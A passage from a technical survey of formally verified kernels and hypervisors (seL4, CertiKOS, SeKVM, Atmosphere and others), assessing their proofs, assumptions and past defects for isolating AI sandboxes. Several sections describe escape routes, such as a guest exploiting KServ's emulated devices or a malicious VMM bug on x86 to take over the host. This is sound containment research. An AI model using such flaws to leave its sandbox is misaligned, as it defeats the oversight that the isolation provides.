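| 64-bit Arm as hypervisor | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | no | yes, without the fast path | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | no | yes | – | – | – |
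| 64-bit x86 | no | yes, without the fast path | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 as hypervisor | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Several cores under one kernel | varies | – | – | – | – |

The fast path is an optimised route through the kernel for frequent operations. The first row describes one 32-bit Arm board. For another, which supports floating-point arithmetic, the Foundation lists only functional correctness. The RISC-V entry for the binary may be out of date, since Heiser says translation validation is linked to formal specifications of both the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets.

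The 64-bit Arm version matters most for sandboxes because it is the only one in the table with both a hypervisor mode and proofs of integrity and confidentiality. Heiser was still waiting for the confidentiality proof in March 2026, and the seL4 Foundation announced later that year that the company Proofcraft had completed it.

Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) why this version needed new proof techniques. The kernel loads the contents of a VCPU object from memory into the processor's physical registers, where they may remain after the kernel switches to another guest. The proof has to show that the next guest can't read them. Floating-point registers cause the same difficulty.

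On 64-bit Arm, an operator still has to trust the compiler, because the Foundation lists no translation validation for that architecture. A poster by Nick Spinale at the 2026 summit describes work to extend the validation tools.

Proof coverage is much worse on x86, where it includes the plain kernel but not VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. Sandboxes that run as virtual machines on Intel servers therefore have no seL4 proof for the part that isolates them. Developers still build on the VT-x version, and at the same summit Bill Nguyen of UNSW presented a VMM that runs Windows on x86 under seL4.

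The mixed-criticality (MCS) version adds control over processor time. A system could limit a network driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of the processor, so that it can't starve more important tasks. The same kind of limit could keep a sandboxed guest from monopolising the machine. Heiser expected the verification to finish in 2027. Proofcraft completed functional correctness on RISC-V in 2026 and is working on 64-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2027 as the target for verifying the C code. Until then, a system can't have both time budgets and the complete security proofs in one kernel.

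### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation publishes its assumptions in detail:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, and a similar number elsewhere, handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware. Reviewers have checked them by hand.
- **Boot code.** The proof starts once the kernel is in memory and in a correct initial state. About 1,200 lines run before that point. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification, but the current proof doesn't include it.
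- **Hardware.** The processor has to work as the model predicts, and the kernel has to manage its caches correctly.
- **Devices.** The proof assumes that no device writes to memory behind the processor's back. A network card could break this assumption, and no verified version models the IOMMU that would restrain it.
- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing channels, which a project called time protection aims to close.

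The proof fully verifies how seL4 manages virtual memory for user programs, including control of their page tables. But page tables also affect how the kernel reaches its own memory, and here the proof relies on a weaker kind of argument, based on a simplified model. The team worked out which conditions would justify that model and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle can't check that the list of conditions is complete. The Foundation acknowledges that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

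The assumption about devices is especially important for AI sandboxes because an AI agent usually needs a network connection. The Foundation holds that drivers for devices with direct access to memory "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to hold. Most drivers in use have not been formally verified.

This list is still short compared with what one has to trust in Linux. An auditor can closely read 1,540 lines of assembly and boot code, which nobody can do for a whole mainstream kernel.

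### Defects since 2009

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defect since the integrity proof was finished. This is the project's own count, but the code is public and the developers run hundreds of tests for every change. Independent evidence comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the Foundation cites, describes about six processor-years of automated tests on CompCert. The middle part of every other compiler tested had errors of a kind that the testers did not find in CompCert's.

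The count of functional-correctness defects leaves out mistakes in the specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a bug on Arm in which the kernel could undo a VMM's changes to a guest's timer registers. Barry found it while proving integrity for 64-bit Arm, after the functional-correctness proof for that architecture was complete. Alison Felizzi also found it independently. The release notes don't identify whether the error was in the specification or in an assumed hardware operation, but users could have run into the bug in either case.

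Many serious defects affected versions without a proof. From version 4 to version 13, the kernel kept incorrect records for VCPU objects on x86 with VT-x. A thread that created several of these objects from the same untyped memory could crash the whole machine. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, a company building a cloud platform on seL4, found and fixed the error. A malicious VMM could also crash the multicore hypervisor version on Arm.

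In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation fixed the flaw most relevant to sandboxes. On x86, a malicious VMM working with a malicious guest could make the kernel jump to an address of their choosing and run their code with full privilege. The guest couldn't do this alone, but malware in the guest could have taken over the machine if it had first broken into the VMM. Heiser leaves the VMM out of the trusted computing base because the kernel confines it, but that reasoning fails on a version where nobody has proved this confinement. The version 13 release notes instead describe VMMs as generally "trusted, albeit not verified code".

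Other defects did affect verified versions, in areas where the proof relies on assumptions. One crashed 32-bit Arm systems. A thread could map a page, remove the page table that contained the mapping, and then ask the kernel to do cache maintenance on the page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still mapped, so it caused a fault in its own code. Every release before the fix had this bug, which the Foundation rates critical. The proof didn't cover it because it assumes cache operations work correctly. Four months earlier, Heiser had listed kernel crashes among the things that verification rules out, though he noted that the proof's assumptions still apply.

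The same release fixed a leak in PAR_EL1, an Arm register that holds the result of an address lookup. The kernel didn't save and restore the register when switching between threads in hypervisor mode, so one guest kernel could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The 2013 seL4 paper had warned of this kind of gap, describing a processor with extra registers that the model left out. The flaw affected only PAR_EL1, and an attacker needed precise timing to exploit it.

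A third case resembles the unerased page in the toy hypervisor. On some Arm processors, seL4 cleared a page but the zeros didn't reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The seL4 Foundation considered an attack unlikely because systems already avoid reusing memory across security boundaries.

The developers have since looked for more flaws of this kind. For version 17, released after July 2026, they audited the code that the proofs don't cover, including such code in verified versions. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues the developers fixed, but didn't explain in its announcement how Anthropic found them.

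### Where seL4 runs

Heiser reports that NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since the ONVO L60 of 2024, that the company MEP uses it in an air-to-ground communication system, and that it is deployed in national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has studied seL4 since 2016 and built products on it. The engineering company DornerWorks is writing a VMM for an seL4-based satellite platform, so that old flight software can run in a virtual machine while engineers move it over piece by piece.

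In the best-known test of seL4, the American defence research agency DARPA invited people at the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference to "steal this drone", and nobody managed to compromise the seL4-based system. Heiser reports this in one sentence and doesn't specify which parts attackers could reach. This matters because malware in an AI sandbox can already run code on the system, while the attackers may have had only a radio link to the drone. Without those details, the exercise is weak evidence about sandboxes, and a failed attack at a conference could never show as much as the proofs do.

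None of these deployments resembles a data centre that starts and stops thousands of virtual machines. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW calls the use of seL4 on servers "underexplored" and presents a prototype, Carrels, that creates and removes isolated containers while the system runs. Neutrality's platform, Atoll, is meant to keep different customers' workloads apart on ordinary hardware, with a proof of isolation.

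The expertise seL4 requires is another obstacle to its adoption. It comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and most successful projects so far have either worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. Heiser expects newer operating systems built on seL4, such as LionsOS, to make adoption easier.

### Why the proofs stop at one core

The main remaining limit is that seL4 is "the world's most highly assured operating system kernel" "only when running on a single core", as Corey Lewis of Proofcraft notes in a footnote in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (2024).

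The existing proof treats the kernel as a sequential program, so once a page is known to be free, it stays free until the kernel changes it. If two cores share the kernel's data, one core might allocate the page between the other's check and its update. Two operations of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. To cover every interleaving, a multicore proof must show that each fact it uses stays true whatever another core does in the meantime. Much of the original proof consists of facts for which the sequential model made this unnecessary.

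The multicore version of seL4 avoids most interleaving with a big kernel lock, which lets only one core at a time run kernel code, but some interleaving bugs can still occur. The July 2026 release fixed one on x86 that appeared when one core was stopping another just as the second was entering the lock. The kernel then recorded the wrong resume point for the interrupted thread. Tests can easily miss such bugs because they depend on precise timing.

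Zhu and colleagues at UNSW found that the lock can also add around 50% to the time critical seL4 operations take. These operations are so short that locking makes up a large share of the total.

Their alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy has its own memory and never touches another's data, so it needs no lock, and the kernel proof can still treat it as a sequential program. User programs on different cores can communicate through shared pages, which the kernels map but don't use. A program signals another core by sending it an interrupt. Version 14 added a capability for this on Arm, which lets the system control which programs may send which signals. Zhu reports that the design scales better than the locked version and that operations take about as long as on a single core.

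The multikernel proof is unfinished. Something has to divide the machine's memory among the kernels before they start, and an error in that step would let two kernels use the same page. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality notes that the memory map supplied by a server's firmware doesn't contain enough information to do this. He proposes a separate program that runs before seL4 and gives each kernel a list of its resources. The seL4 Foundation plans to complete the multikernel verification in the third quarter of 2028, with partial results before then.

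Riverside Research, an American non-profit, has prototyped another arrangement on x86. One core runs the only copy of the kernel, and the other cores run user programs and forward their system calls to it. This also keeps the kernel sequential, but programs on the other cores have to wait for a reply to every call.

A multikernel makes some ordinary tasks harder. A thread can't simply move to a less busy core, because that core runs a different kernel. A guest with four virtual processors on four cores would probably have to span four kernels. Software outside the verified code would have to keep those kernels' mappings of the guest's memory consistent.

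## Multiprocessor proofs: CertiKOS and SeKVM

A multikernel keeps seL4's single-core proof usable by giving each core its own kernel. CertiKOS and SeKVM are instead verified kernels whose cores share data, as they do in Linux. KVM lets a single guest run on several cores at once.

### Two cores, one page table

In the toy hypervisor, suppose page 2 is free and the manager calls map(A, 1, 2) on core 1 and map(B, 1, 2) on core 2 at the same moment:

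1. Core 1 checks page 2 and finds it free.
2. Core 2 checks page 2 and also finds it free.
3. Core 1 records A as the owner and adds the page to A's table.
4. Core 2 records B as the owner and adds the page to B's table.

Both guests can now read and write page 2, even though map preserves the ownership invariant on a single core.

The usual remedy is a lock, and the code that a core runs while holding it is the critical section. Programmers can still make this section too short, as Li and colleagues discovered in an early version of SeKVM. To give a page to a guest, one core removed it from the host's stage-2 table, recorded the guest as its owner and then mapped it for the guest. Another core, handling a page fault from the host, could check the ownership record just before it changed and then put the page back in the host's table. The host could then read the guest's memory. The developers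 fixed this by holding the lock until the mapping was complete.

The memory management unit (MMU) looks up addresses in the page tables whenever a guest accesses memory, even while a core holds one of these locks. Li and colleagues give the example of a faulty function that should map an address to page p. Inside the critical section, it first writes p + 1 and then corrects the entry to p. If page p + 1 contains another guest's data, a program on a second core can read it in the meantime. The function would still pass a refinement proof that compares only the states before and after the critical section, because the table ends up correct.

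Different cores can also see memory accesses in different orders. Tao, Yao and colleagues illustrate this in *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* with two variables, x and y, that start at 0. Core 1 reads x and then writes 1 to y. Core 2 reads y and then writes the value it read to x. However these four steps interleave, at least one core reads 0. On an Arm processor, both can read 1, because core 1's steps use different addresses and the hardware may do the write first. A machine is sequentially consistent if every result it produces could come from some interleaving of the cores' steps. Arm processors also allow other results, a behavior called relaxed memory.

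### CertiKOS: proving a lock once

CertiKOS is a framework for building verified kernels in layers. Gu, Shao and colleagues used it to build mC2, a kernel with 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly (*Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, 2019). mC2 can also act as a hypervisor, and ran three Linux guests on an unmanned ground vehicle.

Each layer provides a set of operations with specifications, and its code may use only the operations of the layer below. Once engineers have proved that a layer's code refines its specification, they can verify higher layers using the specification instead of the code.

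The ticket lock shows how this works. Like a shop counter with numbered tickets, it stores two numbers: the next ticket and the ticket now being served. To acquire the lock, a core takes the next ticket and increases that number by one in a single indivisible instruction. It then waits until the "now serving" number matches its ticket. To release the lock, it increases the "now serving" number by one.

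At the lowest layer, the proof records each lock acquisition as a series of events in a log: take a ticket, read the number being served, read it again, enter. Events from other cores can fall between any two of these. Gu and colleagues prove that two cores can never hold the lock at the same time, because every waiting core has a different ticket. They also prove that the wait ends. If every core gets to run within *a* steps and every holder releases the lock within *b* steps, a waiting core checks the number at most *a* × *b* × (number of cores) times.

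The next layer can then replace the series with one event, "core c acquired the lock". A function that takes the lock, performs two operations and releases it becomes a single event one layer higher. If two cores each call this function once, their instructions can interleave in many ways, but a proof at the higher layer only has to cover two orders.

To verify the code on one core, the proof represents the other cores as an environment that can add any events to the log within stated rules, such as the rule that whoever holds a lock releases it in time. This lets engineers reason about the code almost as if it were sequential. They then prove that each core follows the rules the others rely on, and combine the results.

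The model also tracks which core has checked out each block of shared memory. A program gets stuck in the model if it accesses a block that its core hasn't checked out. Proving that the kernel never gets stuck therefore rules out data races, in which two cores access the same data without synchronisation and at least one of them writes.

The proof exposed an error in the original lock, which had passed all the team's tests. A core waited while the number being served was less than its ticket. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so the count returns to 0 after about four billion tickets. A core with ticket 0 would then have proceeded immediately, even if another core held the lock. The team also found that a queue design from a popular operating-systems textbook could hang.

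The main theorem concerns the kernel code K, a model of a multicore x86 machine, and a specification L of the system calls. For every program P that never gets stuck when it runs on L,

behaviours(K and P on the x86 model) ⊆ behaviours(P on L).

The CertiKOS theorem establishes refinement for the kernel together with any program that runs on it. It rules out buffer overflows and data races in the kernel and guarantees that every system call eventually returns.

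The CertiKOS proof does not establish that guests are isolated. Li and colleagues note that the CertiKOS team proved noninterference only for an earlier sequential kernel without virtual machines. They add that the CertiKOS model leaves out the MMU's reads of a shared page table, so the faulty function that briefly writes p + 1 would pass verification. Ronghui Gu co-wrote both papers, so the criticism comes partly from within the CertiKOS team.

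mC2's proof assumes sequential consistency. Gu and colleagues expected it to carry over to real x86 processors, which reorder memory accesses less than Arm's do, but they had not formalised that argument. They also left the boot loader, the start-up code and some drivers unverified.

The earlier sequential kernel took two person-years. The work on concurrency took about two more, half of it on the framework. It added about 50,000 lines of proof scripts and 45,000 lines of specifications, definitions and lemmas.

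### SeKVM: verifying part of an existing hypervisor

The CertiKOS team designed mC2 for verification, whereas KVM's developers did not plan for it. Li and colleagues count more than two million lines of code in KVM and the Linux kernel it belongs to. Their approach, microverification, splits such a system into an untrusted part and a small verified core that enforces isolation.

The core, KCore, runs at EL2. The rest, KServ, includes the host's Linux kernel and runs at the less privileged EL1. KServ has its own stage-2 table, so KCore can restrict its memory access just as it restricts a guest's.

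When a guest needs a new page, KCore saves the guest's registers in private memory before KServ runs and proposes a page. KCore checks that the page doesn't belong to another guest and that none of KServ's devices can reach it. It then removes the page from KServ's table before adding it to the guest's. Because of these checks, Linux's complicated allocation code can stay unverified.

These checks are easy to get wrong. Before verification, KCore accepted a 2 MB page after checking the owner of only the first of the 512 ordinary pages inside it. KServ could have used this to access a guest's memory.

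KCore has 3,800 lines of C and assembly, plus a verified cryptographic library of about 10,000 lines. The team changed 1,500 lines of existing KVM code and added 70 to QEMU. Restructuring KVM took one person-year and the proof took two. The proof has 32,700 lines, about nine per line of KCore, compared with about 24 per line of C in seL4's first proof. This comparison is rough because the two projects proved different properties.

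The KCore proof has 34 layers in the style of CertiKOS, with an extra rule that makes them "security-preserving". For each page-table operation, the proof lists the values that another core could see while the operation runs. The rule requires the code's list to be a sublist of the specification's. The specification for mapping a page allows only the old entry and the new one, and a correct function produces the same two. The faulty function fails because it also produces the entry for page p + 1 in between.

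The rule also lets higher layers treat the operation as a single step, like the acquisition of a lock in CertiKOS. If other cores can see only the old entry or the new one, every read by the MMU gives the same result as a read just before or just after the operation.

### What the split costs

Li and colleagues measured how long basic operations take on an AMD server with eight Arm cores. Tao and colleagues report the same figures and add results from an HP server. The numbers are processor cycles, with the increase over ordinary KVM in brackets.

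| Operation | KVM, AMD | SeKVM, AMD | KVM, HP | SeKVM, HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercall that does nothing | 2,896 | 3,720 (28%) | 2,275 | 4,695 (106%) |
| Use of a device emulated in the host kernel | 3,831 | 4,864 (27%) | 3,144 | 7,235 (130%) |
| Use of a device emulated by QEMU | 9,288 | 10,903 (17%) | 7,864 | 15,501 (97%) |
| Signal between virtual processors | 8,816 | 10,699 (21%) | 7,915 | 13,900 (76%) |

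The HP server does worse because it has a very small translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the cache where a processor keeps recent address translations. SeKVM needs more TLB entries because it maps KServ's memory in small pages. Tao and colleagues consider the AMD server more typical.

Most programs rarely use these operations. In tests with five workloads, including a web server, two databases and a compilation of the Linux kernel, SeKVM was less than 10% slower than KVM on both servers. On the HP server, this was still true with 32 guests running at once. The five workloads do not include bulk sending over a network, which had the worst slowdown in the earlier tests. The guest has to call KCore for each packet to share the memory that contains it.

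### Whether verifying the core is enough

Li and colleagues claim they can prove the security of the entire hypervisor "by verifying the core alone". This is true if security means protecting guests' private data. The proof allows KServ to do anything with the memory in its own table and make any hypercalls in any order. It assumes nothing about how Linux behaves, so even an attacker who controls the host kernel can't read a guest's private memory or registers.

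The proof assumes that guests encrypt their network and disk traffic, which passes through KServ. It doesn't guarantee that guests keep running, because KServ decides when each one runs and an attacker who controls it could stop a guest altogether.

The larger gap for an AI sandbox is that the theorem mainly protects guests from the host and from each other, while a sandbox also has to protect the host from its guest. A guest can't access KServ's private memory directly, but it can send requests to the devices that KServ emulates. The proof treats these requests as permitted communication and doesn't cover what KServ's code does with them. Malware in the guest could exploit a flaw in that code and take over the host's Linux kernel. It could then read the host's files and use its network connection, which most people would call an escape, although the verified KCore would still protect other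 guests' private memory. An operator who wants to keep an AI system out of the host has to trust KServ or keep nothing valuable where KServ can reach it.

The proof of KCore also has gaps. The team had to trust the compiler and didn't formally link the proofs of the C code, the assembly code and the cryptographic library.

### From a simple memory model to Arm hardware

Li and colleagues proved SeKVM secure in a sequentially consistent model. They argued briefly that the result also holds on Arm because KCore's locks contain barriers, instructions that prevent the processor from moving memory accesses past them. Tao and colleagues, who included four of the five original researchers, later acknowledged that the earlier work hadn't shown how its proofs hold on relaxed memory and supplied the missing argument.

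One example is a ticket lock without barriers. Core 1 holds the lock while it assigns an identification number to a new virtual machine. Core 2, which is waiting to do the same, predicts that the wait is over and reads the next free number before core 1 has updated it. Core 1 releases the lock before core 2 checks the prediction, so the check passes and core 2 keeps the number it read. Two virtual machines then get the same identification number. The same code can be proved correct in a sequentially consistent model.

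Verifying a whole hypervisor directly in a relaxed model would be impractical, because the proof would have to consider every order in which writes could take effect. Tao and colleagues instead identify six conditions under which the simpler model is sound:

1. The kernel accesses shared memory only under synchronisation, except in the code for locks and page tables.
2. Barriers guard the critical sections and the synchronisation code.
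3. If cores share the kernel's own page table, the kernel only fills empty entries in it and never changes existing ones.
4. In whatever order the writes of a page-table update take effect, a lookup finds the old mapping, the new mapping or a page fault.
5. After removing or changing a mapping, the kernel executes a barrier and then clears the old translation from the TLB.
6. Guests and user programs can't write to kernel memory, and the kernel's proof doesn't depend on what they put in their own memory.

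If a kernel meets these conditions, then by the theorem every behaviour it can have on Arm's relaxed memory also occurs in the sequentially consistent model. Guest code may break all the rules, so the last condition allows a different guest program to produce the matching behaviour in the sequentially consistent model.

The proof takes any run on Arm and constructs a sequential run with the same results. If two critical sections access the same data, the barriers force one to come before the other. If two accesses involve different data and neither depends on the other, their order doesn't affect the results.

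KCore meets the fourth condition because of how it updates page tables, which are multilevel trees. To add a mapping, it inserts any missing tables, each filled with zeros, and then writes the final entry if that entry is empty. If another core sees these writes out of order, part of the path still looks empty and the lookup causes a page fault. Removing a mapping takes only one write, so no core can see it half done. The data oracles help with the sixth condition because the proof already covers every value KCore might read from a guest.

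The general theorem took 3,400 lines of proof, and showing that SeKVM meets its conditions took another 3,800. The security proof had grown to 34,200 lines with support for a second page-table format. The team applied the theorem without changing SeKVM's code or the existing proofs, and it verified versions of SeKVM for eight Linux releases. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, the code and proofs are public and the work received a "Results Reproduced" badge.

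The result still depends on an accurate model of Arm processors. Other researchers had proved that the underlying model matches a formal specification of Arm's memory behaviour, but only for user-level code, so Tao and colleagues had to add the MMU's behaviour. They note that the six conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A kernel that breaks one may still be correct, but its developers would have to prove that another way.

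### Hyper-V and pKVM

Microsoft's Hyper-V would probably break the first condition, since several cores update some of its data structures without locks. Engineers started verifying it in the late 2000s in Verisoft XT, a joint project of Microsoft and German researchers. Microsoft's *VCC* puts Hyper-V at about 60,000 lines of C and assembly, while Reid's notes on a 2009 paper about the project give 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly.

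The project used an automatic prover for C, described in *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009). The prover's annotations include contracts for functions and invariants for data types. For concurrent code, the engineers relied heavily on two-state invariants, which restrict how shared data may change from one step to the next. For example, the number being served in a ticket lock may only stay the same or go up by one.

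Hyper-V was only partly verified. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* reports that, when the project ended in 2010, the team had verified "crucial and tricky portions" but was far from an overall theory of correctness, even on paper. Part of the difficulty was that the compiler and prover assumed a working stack and memory map, which the hypervisor's own code had to create. Researchers worked out much of the missing theory over the next two years. Li and colleagues put the verified share of Hyper-V at 20% and note that its global security properties remained unproven.

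Google's pKVM, the hypervisor for protected virtual machines on Android, extends Linux's KVM. According to the Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture*, it restricts access to what runs inside guests marked as protected. In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues considered full verification too hard to adopt and tested pKVM against a specification instead. The specification serves as a test oracle, which determines the correct result for each test. In the toy hypervisor, an oracle would compute what the ownership record and tables should contain after a map call and compare that with what the code produced. This can catch errors that don't cause a crash, but only in the cases the tests reach.

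*cn pKVM hyp allocator*, a guide to a code repository, explains how to verify the pKVM hypervisor's memory allocator with CN, a verification tool for C. The allocator is only one part of pKVM, so even a complete proof of it would not establish that pKVM isolates its guests.

pKVM also has a security certificate. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced that it had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security evaluation scheme. Slashdot's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve SESIP Level 5*, from August 2025, names Dekra as the laboratory that did the testing. The certificate shows that pKVM passed Dekra's evaluation, which is useful evidence for a phone maker but much weaker than a theorem about every sequence of hypercalls.

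## Kernels designed for automatic provers

The engineers on the Hyper-V project used an automatic prover on code that was not designed for one. Later teams chose a prover first and designed their kernels around it. This saves a lot of proof work, but it restricts what the kernel can do and adds to what its users must trust.

### From code to a search for counterexamples

A verifier based on an SMT solver translates a function and its annotations into a logical formula that describes a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but causes a runtime error or a result that breaks the postcondition. The solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it proves that none exist, the function is correct. If it finds some, the engineer gets a concrete failing case. The solver may also run out of time, leaving the engineer with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

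Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, give an example from page-table code checked with Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The function returns the highest physical address on a processor whose addresses have w bits. In simplified notation:

```
fn max_address(w) -> result
    requires 32 <= w <= 52
    ensures  result < 2^52
{
    assert (1 << w) > 1      by bit_vector
    assert (1 << w) <= 2^52  by bit_vector
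    return (1 << w) - 1
}
```

Only the line with "return" runs. The expression 1 << w shifts a binary 1 left by w places, which gives 2ʷ. The programmer must also write the precondition ("requires"), the postcondition ("ensures") and two hints. The hints make Verus treat the numbers as strings of bits so that it can prove that the subtraction can't go below zero and that the result is small enough.

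If the upper limit in the precondition were 53, the postcondition would fail for w = 53. A failed check doesn't always mean the code is wrong, though. If the precondition allowed w = 0, the first hint would be false because 2⁰ is 1, but the function would still correctly return 0.

This query is easy because it involves a single number. Kernels also contain lists and trees that can grow without limit, and proofs about those normally need induction. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that SMT solvers have no built-in support for induction and can unroll a recursive definition only a finite number of times.

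### Hyperkernel: system calls without open-ended loops

Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, avoided the problem by removing unbounded loops and recursion from the kernel. They started from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, and redesigned its system calls so that each takes at most a small, fixed number of steps, however many files or pages the system has.

For example, the Unix call dup creates a second reference to an open file and puts it in the lowest free slot of a table. Finding that slot takes longer as the table grows. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the slot and the kernel only checks that it is free. The toy hypervisor's map call is likewise finite because the manager names the page. Freeing a dead process's memory would also need a loop, so other programs free it with one system call per page.

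Without open-ended loops, the verifier can follow every path through a system call and put them all in one formula. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation, a form the compiler produces between C and machine code. If s ~ c means that specification state s matches code state c and that the code's invariant holds, the verifier must prove for every s, c and system-call argument x that

s ~ c ⇒ f_spec(s, x) ~ f_code(c, x),

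where each f gives the state after the call. This is the forward simulation described earlier, with exactly one step on each side. The verifier passes the negation to the SMT solver Z3, and the proof succeeds if Z3 shows that nothing satisfies it.

The wording of a property can determine whether the solver finishes. To state that no two processes share a top-level page table, Nelson and colleagues required a reverse map from each such page to its owner. The more obvious formulation, which compares every pair of processes, worked badly in practice. The toy's invariant uses the same idea as the reverse map, since own(p) maps each page to the guest that owns it.

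Z3 checked all 50 system calls and other handlers in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Raising the maximum number of pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change the verification time. The specifications and invariant took 1,264 lines, compared with 7,419 lines of kernel code. One of the researchers could verify a newly written system call within an hour.

The researchers also wrote a short list of general properties, such as that a process can write only to its own pages. This exposed a mistake in both the detailed specification and the code. The kernel could reclaim pages of an IOMMU's page table while a device's entry still pointed to them.

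The restrictions greatly limit Hyperkernel's functionality. Nelson and colleagues moved the usual Unix calls for starting programs and mapping memory into libraries outside the kernel. Hyperkernel has no threads or shared memory pages, and it runs on only one processor core. Nelson and colleagues note that seL4's revocation of capabilities would not fit their method, because revocation may have to work through a data structure of unbounded size. They also didn't prove that the scheduler eventually runs every process.

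Each process runs as a guest under the processor's virtualization support. This gives the kernel its own simple page tables, so the proof doesn't have to deal with how the kernel's addresses map to physical memory. A minimal system call is slower than on Linux (490 cycles instead of 125), but programs can handle their own page faults faster (615 cycles instead of 2,917).

Hyperkernel's isolation properties, which cover the pages a process can reach, are weaker than noninterference. UNSAT's project page, *Hyperkernel*, lists a later framework, Nickel, that extends or reuses the verifier for information-flow control.

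### Rust's ownership rules and Verus

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues note in *Verus* that earlier projects sometimes gave up expressiveness to get powerful automation. Verus relies on Rust's type system to avoid some of that trade-off.

Rust limits the problem of two pointers leading to the same memory by giving every value one owner. While one part of a program holds a reference that can modify a value, no other part can use that value. The compiler enforces these rules, so Verus can leave most questions about overlapping memory out of the formula. Chen and colleagues write that this makes the queries simpler "by orders of magnitude".

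Kernels also need structures that these rules don't allow, such as doubly linked lists. For these, Verus separates a pointer's address from the permission to use it. The permission exists only in the proof and records the value stored at that address, much like ℓ ↦ v in separation logic. Code can copy the address freely but can't duplicate the permission. Freeing the memory consumes the permission, so code that uses the pointer afterwards fails verification. The compiler removes permissions from the finished program, so they don't slow it down.

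Rust's ownership model doesn't suit every kernel design. Nelson and colleagues wrote their first version of Hyperkernel in Rust but abandoned it, partly because each of the kernel's many entry points had to establish ownership of the memory it used.

### Atmosphere, a microkernel in Rust

Chen and colleagues used Verus to build Atmosphere, a microkernel for x86 processors. Atmosphere isolates "containers", its term for groups of processes with reserved memory and processor cores. A container can create others inside its own reservation, so containers form a tree of any depth.

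Many proofs about this tree need the path from the root to each container. Chen and colleagues keep the permissions for all containers in one flat map, so they can state the required property for every container and depth at once: the first d entries of a container's path must equal the path of the container at depth d on that path. This avoids the induction that would be needed if each child's path were defined from its parent's. They store page-table permissions the same way. One difficult step in the page-table proof took about 30 lines, while NrOS, a comparable project with nested ownership, needed around 200.

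Atmosphere has 6,048 lines of verified code and 20,098 lines of specification and proof, or about 3.3 per line of code. Specifications make up 14,300 of those lines, leaving roughly one line of proofs and hints per line of code. Automation can't remove the need for people to write and review the specifications. The verified parts took about one and a half person-years, and the whole system took less than two and a half. A full check takes 15 seconds on a recent laptop.

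The proof shows that the code refines its specification. Another proof covers two untrusted containers, A and B, which may communicate with a verified container but not with each other. No system call by A changes B's observable state or the results of B's own calls. The observable state includes memory quotas, address spaces and the state of processes. Chen and colleagues don't mention the contents of pages, so it is unclear whether this theorem would rule out the toy hypervisor's unerased page. A different arrangement of containers would need its own proof, although they expect it to be similar.

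Atmosphere runs on several cores with a big kernel lock, like the multicore version of seL4. Because the MMU can read a page table during an update, the proof treats each write to the table as a separate step. The theorem does not cover timing channels. Some system calls hold the lock for a long time, and the delay can reveal information to other processes.

The design doesn't make Atmosphere slow. Sending a message and getting a reply takes 1,058 cycles, compared with 1,026 on seL4. With packets in batches of 32, an unverified network driver on Atmosphere and a heavily optimised driver on Linux both reached the full speed of a 10-gigabit connection.

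### Protecting a guest from its host

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) uses Verus to verify a security module, also called VeriSMo, for confidential virtual machines, which AMD's processors protect from the hypervisor. The module runs inside the virtual machine with more privilege than the guest's operating system and provides services such as checking code and managing secrets. An AI sandbox mostly needs the reverse, protecting the hypervisor from the virtual machine, but VeriSMo also has to defend itself against a hostile guest operating system.

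Its proof covers functional correctness, memory safety and information flow. Microsoft's *VeriSMo Research Prototype* explains that Rust alone isn't enough because developers of such modules use "unsafe" Rust, which bypasses some of the compiler's checks, and because memory-safe code can still do the wrong thing.

According to the slides for the project's conference talk, *VeriSMo* (2024), the module must handle concurrency both from several processors running it at once and from the untrusted hypervisor and guest acting while it runs.

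Chen and colleagues count 7,915 lines of code in VeriSMo, with only two lines of proof per line of code. They attribute the low ratio partly to VeriSMo's simpler behaviour and partly to its developers' decision to let the solver run longer instead of writing more hints. On the same server with one thread, a full check took 61 minutes for VeriSMo and 3.5 minutes for Atmosphere.

HyperEnclave, a hypervisor that the Chinese company Ant Group uses in production, is also written in Rust. It protects enclaves, the sensitive parts of applications, from the main operating system. In *Verifying Rust Implementation of Page Tables in a Software Enclave Hypervisor*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024) verified page-table code from an early 2022 version. They used the proof assistant Rocq instead of an SMT solver so that they could divide the proof into layers, as in CertiKOS and SeKVM, and state noninterference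 in a general logic.

Rust still saved them work. They modeled memory as separate objects instead of a long array of bytes, so they didn't have to prove that each pointer was valid, had the right type and didn't overlap another. The proof therefore depends on Rust's compiler enforcing memory safety.

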